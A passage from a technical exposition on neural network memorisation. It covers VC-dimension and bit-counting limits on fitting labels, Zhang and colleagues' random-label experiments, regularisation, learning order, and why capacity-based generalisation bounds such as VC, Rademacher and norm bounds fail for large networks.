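The lower limit on the number of weights comes from the VC dimension. For n fixed inputs and p adjustable weights, every neuron's weighted sum is a polynomial in the weights as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive on any input. By Warren's lemma, M polynomials of degree D in p variables have at most 2(2eMD/p)ᵖ sign patterns, where e ≈ 2.718 and M is at least p. Each layer can multiply the number of possible patterns by a factor whose logarithm is about p, ignoring further logarithms, so after L layers the logarithm of the number of patterns is about pL. These patterns must include all 2ⁿ labellings, so n is at most about pL. A network's useful depth is at most its number of weights, so n is at most about p². A ReLU network therefore needs about √n weights to fit every labelling of even one set of n points, and Vardi and colleagues fit every well-separated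 set with about as many.

Threshold units cannot achieve this saving. Maass showed in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* that the largest VC dimension of threshold networks with p weights grows as p log p, so they need at least about n/log n weights to memorise n examples. A threshold unit outputs only 0 or 1, whereas a ReLU can output a long number whose digits later layers extract.

The conditions in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues matter too. Sontag (1997), in *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position'*, proved that for certain classes of smooth functions with p parameters, some sets of 2p + 2 points have labellings that no parameter setting produces. This stays true if the points are shifted slightly, so such sets are not just rare coincidences. A similar result holds for ReLU networks, so fitting every set of n distinct points takes a number of weights proportional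 to n. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) finds the same requirement when the distances between points may be exponentially small in n, where writing down a single position takes about n digits.

The saving also disappears when the labels can be any real numbers. Yang and Yang (2026) explain why in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*. As a network's p weights vary, its lists of n predictions form a set of dimension at most p, because the predictions change at a limited rate within any bounded region of weights. The possible lists of n real labels fill n dimensions, so p must be at least n for the network to fit all of them.

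### The bit-counting limit

A short count shows what the small networks pay for their size. If each of p weights has b bits, the weights have at most 2 to the power pb settings, and each setting gives one labelling of the training inputs. There are 2ⁿ yes-or-no labellings. A network that can produce all of them must satisfy

pb ≥ n.

If a network has p weights of b bits each, and pb is 20 less than the number n of yes-or-no labels, it can fit at most one labelling in about a million. A million random yes-or-no labels therefore require at least 31,250 weights of 32 bits. With ten classes, each label carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images require at least 5,191 such weights. This limit applies to arbitrary labels, and labels that follow a simple rule may need far fewer bits.

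Baum's 1988 paper contains a version of this count. Vardi and colleagues apply it to their own network and find that each of its √n weights must have about √n bits. For a million examples, that is about a thousand weights of a thousand bits each, while computers usually store a weight in 32 bits or fewer. The count also explains why the wave sin(ax) from the first section has infinite VC dimension. If a has b bits, the wave can produce at most 2^b labellings of any set of points.

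*The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion without rounding the weights. A handful of neurons with a sawtooth-shaped activation function can fit any number of points in generic position. But if the weights have a bounded size and each prediction must have the right sign by a clear margin, a two-layer network can fit at most roughly as many random labels as its number of weights times a logarithmic factor.

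For a fixed input dimension, Yang and Yang construct networks of width W and depth L that memorise n separated points when W²L² is about n, ignoring logarithms. Such a network has about W²L weights, or n/L, so a deeper network needs fewer weights but must store them more precisely. The table shows this for a million points with yes-or-no labels, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Width | Depth | Weights | Minimum bits per weight |
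|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The last row covers any network of constant width, such as Vardi and colleagues', which is 12 neurons wide. Yang and Yang get the shapes in between with networks that read several stored examples in parallel, which requires more width but fewer layers.

The same limit applies to transformers, the networks behind language models. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (Yu, Gao and Zhang, 2025) shows that transformers whose weights have a fixed number of digits need a number of weights proportional to n to memorise n sequences in the worst case, ignoring smaller factors. This remains true if the model writes out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain of thought. The intermediate text depends only on the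 input and the weights, so it cannot supply labels that the weights do not contain.

### Data with structure

These theorems concern the worst labelling, and real categories are usually easier. Dirksen and colleagues bound the size of an image network using the arrangement of the two classes instead of the number of images. They cover one class with balls that reach almost as far as the other class. A few large balls are enough far from the boundary, but intricate regions need many small ones. Their network has a first layer of random filters and a second layer with at most one filter per ball. The network's output stays the same when an image shifts, so a ball around one image also covers all its shifted copies.

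Dirksen and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it fitted about the first 90% of the images with relatively few second-layer filters, then needed about one more filter for each further image. On CIFAR-10 this change came after about 40% of the images. They then added three shifted copies of every image. A fully connected network now needed 3.98 times as many second-layer neurons as the convolutional network needed filters on MNIST, and 3.92 times as many on CIFAR-10. Both ratios are close to four, the number of versions of each image. The convolutional network had no such advantage on the original data, where the images are already centred, and it used more weights in total because each second-layer filter is large.

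### Robust and smooth fits

A network can fit every training point and still give a different label a tiny distance away. *Robust memorisation* requires the right label throughout a ball around each point. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) expresses the radius as a fraction ρ of half the smallest distance between points with different labels. At ρ = 1 two balls with different labels would touch, so ρ must be less than 1.

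For ρ up to 1/(5n√d), their constructions need only about √n weights, as for ordinary memorisation (if d is at most about √n). With 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, this limits ρ to 0.000002. The number of weights then rises to about n at ρ = 1/(5√d), and beyond that it grows as nd²ρ⁴, so doubling the radius multiplies it by 16. They also prove that for some data sets the first layer must have at least ρ² times the smaller of n − 1 and d neurons. For ρ near 1, this and their other lower bound require only about 10,000 weights in the example above, ignoring constants, while the construction uses 100 million, so it is still unclear how many weights a large radius requires.

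Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, ask for a function that is smooth everywhere. They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* s, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If a model with p parameters fits noisy labels more closely than the noise level, then, up to constants and logarithms,

s ≥ √(nd/p).

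With about n parameters, s must be at least about √d. Keeping s constant as d grows takes about nd parameters, which is d times as many as are needed just to fit the data.

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional spaces called *isoperimetry*. On a sphere in many dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant s is close to its average almost everywhere, and the probability of a large deviation is about exp(−d/s²). To fit random labels of 1 and −1, the function must be far from its average at a large share of the points. The probability that a given function does this is about exp(−nd/s²). A model with p parameters has roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so one of them can fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/s². This bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a sphere are far apart, so placing a smooth bump at each point, with height equal to its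 label, fits all the labels with n(d + 1) parameters.

The theorem assumes that a small change in a parameter changes the function only slightly, which rules out storing many labels in the digits of one weight. It also needs label noise, since noiseless labels might follow a smooth rule that a small model can represent. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the assumption about the inputs and get the weaker bound √(n/p). They also prove that s must be at least of order n to the power 1/d in the worst case, however many parameters the model has. When n is very large compared with d, some points with different labels are too close together for s to be small.

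Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with earlier experiments on MNIST, and call the comparison highly speculative. Networks in those experiments became robust between about 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The law predicts at least 1 to 10 million, if the images vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions instead of 784. Some of the networks are smaller than this predicted minimum, but the rule of one parameter per example is further off, at 60,000. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. These figures are weak evidence, because the effective dimension is a guess and the experiments measured robust accuracy on test images instead of the Lipschitz constant.

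### Whether gradient descent finds the weights

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent finds them from random starting weights. The previous section's convergence proof does not settle this, because it covers only networks with fixed features.

In a very wide network, however, the features barely change during training. Each neuron contributes so little to the output that tiny changes in many neurons are enough to fit the labels, and few neurons switch between zero and positive on the training inputs. The network then behaves almost like a linear model, with one feature per weight: the derivative of the output with respect to that weight at the start of training. The kernel of these features, in the limit of infinite width, is the *neural tangent kernel*. For the first-layer weights of a two-layer ReLU network without thresholds, and two inputs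 of length 1 at an angle θ, it is

cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π),

the dot product of the inputs times the probability that a random neuron is positive on both. If the matrix of kernel values between training inputs is invertible and the steps are small enough, the training errors shrink to zero just as in the linear model.

Bubeck and colleagues summarise how much width such proofs require. In the early proofs, from 2018 and 2019, the number of neurons needed was a large polynomial in n. Even n² would be 2.5 billion neurons for CIFAR-10, so these results have little bearing on practical networks. Later proofs reduced the requirement to a small polynomial in n and d. Amit Daniely then proved that about n/d neurons are enough when both the inputs and the labels are random, which matches Baum's construction up to a constant factor. Bubeck and colleagues show that about (n/d)·log(1/ε) neurons can fit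 arbitrary labels on well-spread inputs with a relative squared error of ε. But their method adds a few neurons at a time, each group reducing the remaining error by a fixed fraction, instead of training the whole network at once.

Vardi and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can find a perfect fit when the network has far fewer weights than there are examples.

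## Experiments that train networks on random labels

Zhang and colleagues proved that 2n + d weights are enough to fit any labels, and they also tested whether ordinary training finds weights that do so. They replaced the labels on the training images with random ones and trained standard image-recognition networks as usual.

### Random labels and random pixels

Most of the experiments used the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes. The main network was a small version of Inception, a convolutional network, meaning that it slides the same small filters across every part of an image. It has 1,649,402 weights, or about 33 per training image. Zhang and colleagues trained on six versions of the data:

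- **True labels:** the original data.
- **Partly corrupted labels:** with probability p, a class picked at random replaces an image's label.
- **Random labels:** every image gets a class picked at random, which then stays the same throughout training.
- **Shuffled pixels:** one random rearrangement of the pixels applies to every image, in both the training and the test set.
- **Random pixels:** each image gets its own rearrangement.
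- **Gaussian noise:** random numbers with the same mean and variance as the real images replace all the pixels.

The training settings, including the step sizes, stayed the same throughout. The table gives the results for true and random labels without any techniques to prevent overfitting.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
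|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (an older convolutional network) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

Inception fitted all 50,000 random labels, about 5,000 of which were correct by chance. On test images it did no better than guessing, which gives an accuracy of 10%, plus or minus about 0.6 points for a test set of 10,000.

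Inception also fitted the shuffled pixels, the random pixels and the Gaussian noise. With random labels on real photographs, the training error took longer to start falling than with true labels, but then it fell quickly, and training took only a small constant factor longer overall. The network started fitting random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do, so they are easier to give different labels.

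Partly corrupted labels fall between the true labels and fully random ones. At p = 0.5, about 45% of the labels are wrong. Inception reached zero training error at every level of corruption, while its test error rose steadily from about 14% to 90%. At intermediate levels, it learned what remained of the real pattern and also fitted the wrong labels.

ImageNet is a much larger dataset, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. A bigger network, Inception V3, fitted 95.20% of the random labels, although Zhang and colleagues did not adjust any settings for the task. Each random label carries almost ten bits, so the weights had to store roughly 12 million bits. Test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

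### What the comparison rules out

The method is a version of the randomisation test from statistics, which repeats an analysis after destroying the relationship under study. Randomising the labels does not change the images, the architecture, the number of weights or the optimiser, but it raises Inception's test error from 14% to 90%. None of these unchanged factors can explain the difference by itself. For example, stochastic gradient descent alone cannot explain why Inception predicts well when trained on the true labels, because the network trained on random labels used the same optimiser and predicts badly.

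The 90% test error is unsurprising, because nobody can predict labels picked at random. The zero training error is informative because it rules out the idea that training reaches only a small and simple part of what a network can represent. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if the reachable functions formed a simple class, training error would be close to test error whatever the labels were, so a test error of 90% would come with a training error near 90%. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the experiment, says the result excludes explanations that depend only on the set of functions a network can learn and on properties of the training algorithm that do not involve the data. Several standard error bounds, covered in the next section, are of this kind.

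The architecture can still matter in combination with the data. The fully connected network with three hidden layers has more weights than Inception and fits random labels just as well, but its test accuracy on true labels is 33 percentage points lower. A network's ability to fit random labels therefore does little to predict its test accuracy on true labels.

The design also cannot show which property of real data leads to good prediction, because randomising the labels removes all of them at once. Similar images no longer tend to share a label, wheels no longer indicate a vehicle, and no short rule describes the labels. Randomising only some of the labels changes how much of this structure remains, but not which kind. Separating the properties would require changing one while keeping the others. Zhang and colleagues also used stochastic gradient descent in every run, so the comparison does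 not show whether another optimiser would have found a worse predictor. They do conclude that whatever makes optimisation easy cannot be what makes networks predict well, because optimisation stays easy when prediction is impossible.

Models other than neural networks can also behave this way. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, repeats the CIFAR-10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a kernel method that starts from a probability distribution over functions. It fitted the training labels perfectly at every level of corruption, and its test accuracy fell gradually as corruption increased. Wilson argues that any flexible model with a mild preference for simple functions will behave this way, and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization". The result is good evidence that such a preference can be enough to produce this behaviour,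 but it is weaker evidence about neural networks. The kernel specifies a Gaussian process's preference, whereas a network's preference has to come from its architecture and training, and researchers still have to work out what it is.

### Switching regularisers on and off

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without three *regularisers*, which are techniques meant to reduce overfitting. *Weight decay* penalises the sum of squared weights. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen neuron outputs to zero at each training step. *Data augmentation* adds altered copies of the training images, for example with random crops or changes in brightness.

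Regularisation had a small effect on test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a larger one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random crops and weight decay, 89.31% with crops alone, 86.03% with weight decay alone and 85.75% with neither.

| Regularisers | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 92.18% | 77.84% | – |
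| Augmentation only | 92.33% | 72.95% | – |
| Dropout and weight decay | – | – | 91.18% |
| Weight decay only | 90.60% | 67.18% | 87.81% |
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularisers may help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. The last column clearly supports the claim that they are not sufficient, since the network fits about 90% of the random labels despite the regularisers. (The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which did not converge on random labels on CIFAR-10.) Whether regularisers are necessary depends on what counts as good generalisation. Without them, the test accuracy of 59.80% is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, but it is 40 points below the training accuracy, and the three regularisers together remove 45% of the test errors. Most of that gain comes from augmentation, which not only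 restrains the network but also adds the information that a cropped or darker picture of a cat still shows a cat.

Early stopping and batch normalisation can also have a regularising effect without being designed for it. In the ImageNet run without regularisers, stopping when test accuracy peaked would have raised it from 59.80% to 63.16%, though this figure is slightly optimistic because the test set was used to choose the stopping point. Stopping early did not help on CIFAR-10. *Batch normalisation* rescales each layer's outputs within each small batch of examples, and removing it from Inception lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.75% to 82.00%.

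Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that regularisers affect real and random labels differently. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels, varying the strength of each regulariser. Dropout in particular could greatly reduce the fit to random labels, while networks trained on real labels stayed about as accurate on new images. This is compatible with the results above, because a regulariser can slow memorisation even if the network would have predicted well without it.

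### Simple patterns before noise

Arpit and colleagues also tested whether networks fit real data in the same way as noise, by storing each example separately. They trained 100 networks from different starting weights for a single *epoch*, or pass through the training data, and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, many examples were classified correctly in almost every run and others in almost none. When noise replaced the images, the counts varied only as much as they would if every example had the same chance of being misclassified. If a network stored examples separately, they would all be about equally hard to fit, so the uneven difficulty of real examples suggests that the network was using patterns they share. Real images with random labels also varied somewhat in difficulty, which suggests some use of shared patterns there too.

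The order of learning is easiest to see when only some of the labels are random. When 20% to 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on new real examples peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the rest. Arpit and colleagues also estimated how complicated the fitted function was by searching for changes to each image that were too small to see (0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) but would alter its predicted class. The share of images with such a change rose sharply as the network went from learning the real pattern to fitting the noise.

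A small language model also learned the general rule before it memorised wrong labels. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained a transformer on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of them with wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the right answer is 5485). After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the right first digit for nearly all the mislabelled additions, although it had never seen the right answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. Even then, the right first digit could be read from a middle layer about half the time, and the memorised digit replaced it in the last layer.

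Networks do not always learn in this order. Du and colleagues mention *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training data and predicts new examples well only much later. Even when a network learns patterns first, the order does not explain why the patterns it learns quickly are the ones that hold for new data. Arpit and colleagues write that it remains unclear why networks find solutions that generalise, given that they can also fit noise.

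Networks that learn real patterns still retain a lot of information about individual examples. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on ImageNet with true labels and gave each image a second label, chosen at random from 100,000 options. They trained an extra output layer to predict the second label from the network's final features, without letting this change the features. The layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. It failed when the features came from an untrained network, so training on true labels had made the individual images easier to tell apart.

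Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. On ImageNet this raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a smaller collection of photographs in 100 classes, it lowered test accuracy, and on reduced versions of ImageNet it helped only when most of the data remained. They suggest that memorising individual images helps when each class has few examples, because a new image may resemble only one of them. The penalty did not remove all memorisation. When they applied it to the last layer, earlier layers retained more about individual images than before.

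### What a network learns from random labels

A network trained on random labels can still learn something about the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then continued on 25,000 other images. In one setup, the second stage was faster than training from scratch, whether its labels were real or random. In another setup, with different starting weights and a different number of random classes, it was slower. Across their many experiments, the first stage very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it. However, in both of these setups, the final test accuracy on real labels was lower than without the first stage.

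Part of the speed-up occurs simply because training makes the weights larger, which changes the effective step size. Maennel and colleagues therefore scaled the weights back to their original size before the second stage. A benefit remained, and they traced most of it to the first layer, whose weights align with the directions in which the images vary.

A case with two independent Gaussian input coordinates, the first with the larger variance, shows why. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate in every input leaves the distributions of the inputs and the random starting weights unchanged. Because the labels are random, they have no relation to the inputs that the flip could disturb. A first-layer neuron is therefore as likely to end training with weights w₁ and −w₂ as with w₁ and w₂. The average of w₁w₂ must then equal the average of −w₁w₂, so it is zero. The trained weights are therefore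 uncorrelated along the same two axes as the data, although they may vary more along one axis than the other.

Maennel and colleagues prove this for Gaussian inputs with any number of coordinates. The argument fails for real labels, because a flip would change which inputs go with which labels. They still observed the alignment on CIFAR-10 with both real and random labels, and they suggest that a patch of 3 by 3 pixels is too small to reveal much about an image's class.

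To test whether alignment causes the speed-up, the researchers started a simple network with random first-layer filters that had the same variances and correlations as filters trained on random labels. This recovered almost the whole benefit of that training. They then built starting weights from the images alone. When they did this for three layers, test accuracy on real labels was 40% after 100 training steps, compared with 31% from ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, it was 56% compared with 53%.

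The slowdowns seem to come from the later layers, which specialise in the random labels. When the task changed, many neurons in these layers output zero for almost every new image, and a ReLU neuron that outputs zero passes back no gradient. Wider networks had enough active neurons left that they slowed down less.

### Networks that memorise the same labels

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. As training went on, the networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but they disagreed more and more on new images while each became more confident in its predictions. Networks trained on true labels disagreed much less. The networks trained on random labels would have agreed on new images if, for example, each had given a new image the label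 of the most similar training image and all had measured similarity in the same way.

Attri and Guth take this as a sign that networks use no inductive bias (no built-in preference among functions) when they memorise, but their measurements do not fully support this. When noise replaced the images, the 20 networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as if each had picked classes independently at random. With random labels on real photographs, they disagreed somewhat less, so they still had something in common.

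The same study measured how long memorising takes. Attri and Guth trained on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and recorded the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 95%. Each epoch shows every image once, so this is also the number of times the network sees each image. If the images were memorised independently, it should not depend on how many others there are. In fact it fell as the data set grew, roughly following

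a + b/n,

where n is the number of images. The value of a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. The table shows what the formula gives with b = 75,000.

| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

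Attri and Guth find it surprising that unrelated examples help one another, and do not identify the mechanism. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of image presentations, an + b, where a is a constant number per image and b is a fixed number of about 75,000. At their batch size of 108, b is about 700 training steps. One possible explanation is that every network needs a warm-up of that length whatever the data are, and a larger data set spreads it over more images. This would also explain why b is nearly the same in all three cases, but nobody has tested it. The evidence for the formula itself is weak, because each combination of settings had a single run, and the runs with random pixels were irregular.

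Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with more epochs needed to fit noise as the data set grew. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits partly replaced by noise until the networks reached 100% training accuracy. The scoring method can also affect the measured time. In experiments with small transformers on random labels, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that memorisation times were shorter by a factor of two to fourteen when the model was scored after each epoch with dropout off, instead of during the epoch with dropout on.

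The two trends may also apply to different ranges of network size. The formula comes from a fairly wide network that could easily store all 50,000 labels, and it cannot apply once the data exceed what a network can store. In narrower networks, Attri and Guth reached that limit within their 100 epochs. The width needed to memorise random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. The number of weights grows with about the square of the width, so twice as many images required about 1.7 times as many weights.

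## What error bounds based on capacity can and cannot prove

Statistical learning theorists try to bound the generalisation gap in advance, using only the capacity of the model class and the number of examples. A network that has memorised random labels has about as large a gap as possible, so many of their theorems, though correct, give no useful bound for large networks.

### The VC theorem

If a single function is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is a good estimate of its test error. Training error is an average of n independent right-or-wrong outcomes, so by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that it differs from test error by more than t is at most 2exp(−2nt²). With 1,000 examples, the probability that the two differ by more than five percentage points is below 1.4%.

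This argument fails for a trained function because the function depends on the data and may do unusually well on that sample. The usual remedy is to prove *uniform convergence*, which means that training error is close to test error for every function in the class at once. If the class has M functions, the probability that at least one estimate is badly off is at most M times the probability for one function. For an infinite class, the proof instead uses the number of different labellings that the class can produce on 2n inputs. If the VC dimension V is finite and n is at least V/2, this number is at most (2en/V)^V, far fewer than the 2²ⁿ possible labellings when n is large.

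The result is a bound due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. In one standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((V(ln(2n/V) + 1) + ln(4/δ))/n).

This holds for any source of data, as long as the examples are drawn independently from it. Conversely, a class with infinite VC dimension does not have uniform convergence over all data sources. For any n, such a class shatters some set of 2n inputs. Suppose each input is drawn uniformly from this set. The n training examples cover at most half of the set, and some function in the class is right on all the covered inputs and wrong on all the others. Its training error is zero and its test error is at least one half. Zhao states that finite VC dimension exactly characterises learnability when nothing is assumed about the distribution.

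The next table gives the bound on the gap for 50,000 examples and δ = 5%.

| VC dimension | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 50,000 | 1.30 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the last row is *vacuous*, meaning it would be true of any model. A network that can fit every yes-or-no labelling of its own 50,000 training images has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so this bound is vacuous for it. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) mentions a bound for ReLU networks that is proportional to depth times width divided by √n, where n is the number of training examples. For a network with depth 5 and width 1,024 trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, this is about 21, ignoring constants. The bound would fall below 1 only with more than 26 million images.

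### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the worst set of inputs. *Rademacher complexity* uses the actual training inputs instead. Give each input a random label σ of +1 or −1 and find the function h in the class that maximises

(σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))/n.

The Rademacher complexity is the average of this maximum over all random labellings. If h outputs only +1 or −1, the expression is 1 when h matches every label and 0 when it matches half of them.

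For the five positions from the first section, where a positive polynomial value means "yes", the complexity is 0.375 for constants, 0.7 for straight lines and 1 for polynomials of degree four, which fit every labelling. The values for constants and straight lines fall towards zero as the number of examples grows. With 1,000 examples, the complexity for constants is about 0.025.

For such functions, the test error is at most the training error plus the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. Versions for other kinds of output use twice the complexity. Zhang and colleagues point out that the definition of Rademacher complexity closely resembles their experiment with random labels. Networks that fit random labels almost perfectly have a complexity near 1, so the bound is vacuous.

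*Uniform stability* measures how much replacing one training example can change a training algorithm's predictions. Zhang and colleagues also rule it out as an explanation of generalisation, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

### What high capacity implies

One consequence of high capacity is that low training error stops being evidence of a real pattern. Suppose 20 points in the plane have random binary labels and no three of the points lie on a line. By Cover's formula, straight lines can produce 382 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings, so a line could separate the random labels perfectly about once in 2,700 times. A perfect fit by a line would therefore be good evidence that the labels depend on position. A model with 20 independent features can fit the points whatever their labels are, so its perfect fit is not evidence that they do.

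The other consequence is that no guarantee covers every source of data. This follows from a counting argument known as a *no-free-lunch theorem*. Suppose a problem has N possible inputs with yes-or-no labels, and n of them appear in the training data. There are 2 to the power N − n ways to label the remaining inputs, and half of these labellings give "yes" for any particular unseen input. Any prediction for that input is therefore right under half of the labellings, so every method's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over all labellings, is one half.

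For example, if the training data contain every corner of the XOR table except (−1, −1), the labels fit both XOR and the rule "not both", which disagree about the missing corner. The minimum-norm interpolator with all four features predicts 0 there, halfway between the two answers, because that corner's feature vector is at right angles to the other three.

Low capacity does not avoid this problem. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. The training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fit these data, but the first gives 0 at x = 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines, and the second belongs to the class of functions x³ − 4x² + ax + b. Each class has 361 members.

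The bounds on the gap are the same for both classes. But if the true rule is a straight line, the second class will usually have a high training error once there are more data, and if the true rule is the cubic, the first class will. A small class prevents overfitting, but the theory gives no way to know which small class will contain a good rule. Ebtekar and colleagues also show that the counting argument still applies to a learner with experience of earlier problems, because predicting which rule comes next is itself a learning problem.

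None of this implies that a high-capacity model predicts badly on a particular source. The average of one half includes every labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. The VC theorem shows only that, for each n, a class of infinite capacity fails on some source, which may be nothing like the data at hand. For example, a method that gives each new input the label of the nearest training example can fit any labels if the inputs are distinct. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the label is "yes" above 0.5, the method errs only in a narrow strip around 0.5. With 1,000 examples, its expected test error is about 0.05%, compared with 50% when the labels are random.

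### Bounds based on the size of the weights

In 1998, Peter Bartlett proved an error bound for networks of sigmoid neurons, whose outputs stay within a fixed range. The bound depends on the sum of the absolute weights entering each neuron, but not on the number of neurons. The network must classify the training examples with a *margin*, meaning its output is on the correct side of zero by at least some amount γ.

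Rademacher complexity shows why an error bound need not depend on the number of neurons. Suppose the absolute values of a two-layer network's output weights add up to at most A. The network matches random labels most closely when all of this weight is on the one hidden neuron that matches them best, with a plus or minus sign. Its complexity is therefore A times that of a single neuron, whether it has ten neurons or a million. If the margin is γ, the error bound depends on A/γ.

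A bound based on the size of the weights can differ between real and random labels, because fitting random labels usually takes larger weights. But Bartlett's result does not carry over to ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the output weights can be made arbitrarily small. Later bounds use the product of the layers' norms, which this rescaling does not change.

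Nagarajan and Kolter tested two of these later bounds on MNIST. They trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n to the power −0.43, but the bounds rose at least as fast as n to the power 0.68. Doubling the training data therefore cut the test error by about a quarter and raised the bounds by at least 60%. The weights moved further from their starting values as the data set grew, which more than cancelled the division by √n in the bounds. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, but a bound that rises while the error falls can't explain why more data help.

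### Nagarajan and Kolter's counterexample

A smaller class that describes more precisely what training produces might give a useful bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a case in which even the smallest possible class does not.

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, n. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n, and the noise part is a Gaussian vector with a squared length of about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which sets the weights to the sum of y times the input over the training examples.

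The signal weights become 2nu, so on any example they contribute 2nu · 2yu = 4y, which has the correct sign. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

- **On a new example,** the noise vector is almost at right angles to all the stored ones. If D is 1,000n, the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. It rarely outweighs the signal of 4, and the test error is about 0.004%.
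- **On a training example,** the noise vector meets its own stored copy and adds about 32 in the correct direction. Multiplied by the label, the output is about 36.
- **On a training example with its noise vector reversed,** the stored copy counts against the correct label. The output times the label is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every training example produces a "bad" data set on which the classifier misclassifies every example. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric, the bad data set is exactly as likely as the original.

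Uniform convergence requires a collection of typical data sets, with total probability at least 1 − δ, on which training error is close to test error for every classifier in the class. Suppose the class contains only the classifiers that gradient descent produces from these data sets. If δ is at most one quarter, a random data set and its reversed version are both in the collection with probability at least one half. For some such pair, as described above, the classifier trained on the first data set has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in the second. The bound on the gap between training and test error must therefore be nearly 1, even if every classifier in the class predicts new examples almost perfectly.

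A norm-based bound fails here for a related reason. Its usual penalty is the length of the weight vector times the length of the inputs, divided by the margin times √n. Here the weight vector has length about 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the margin is about 36, so the penalty is about 0.9 before constants, however large n is.

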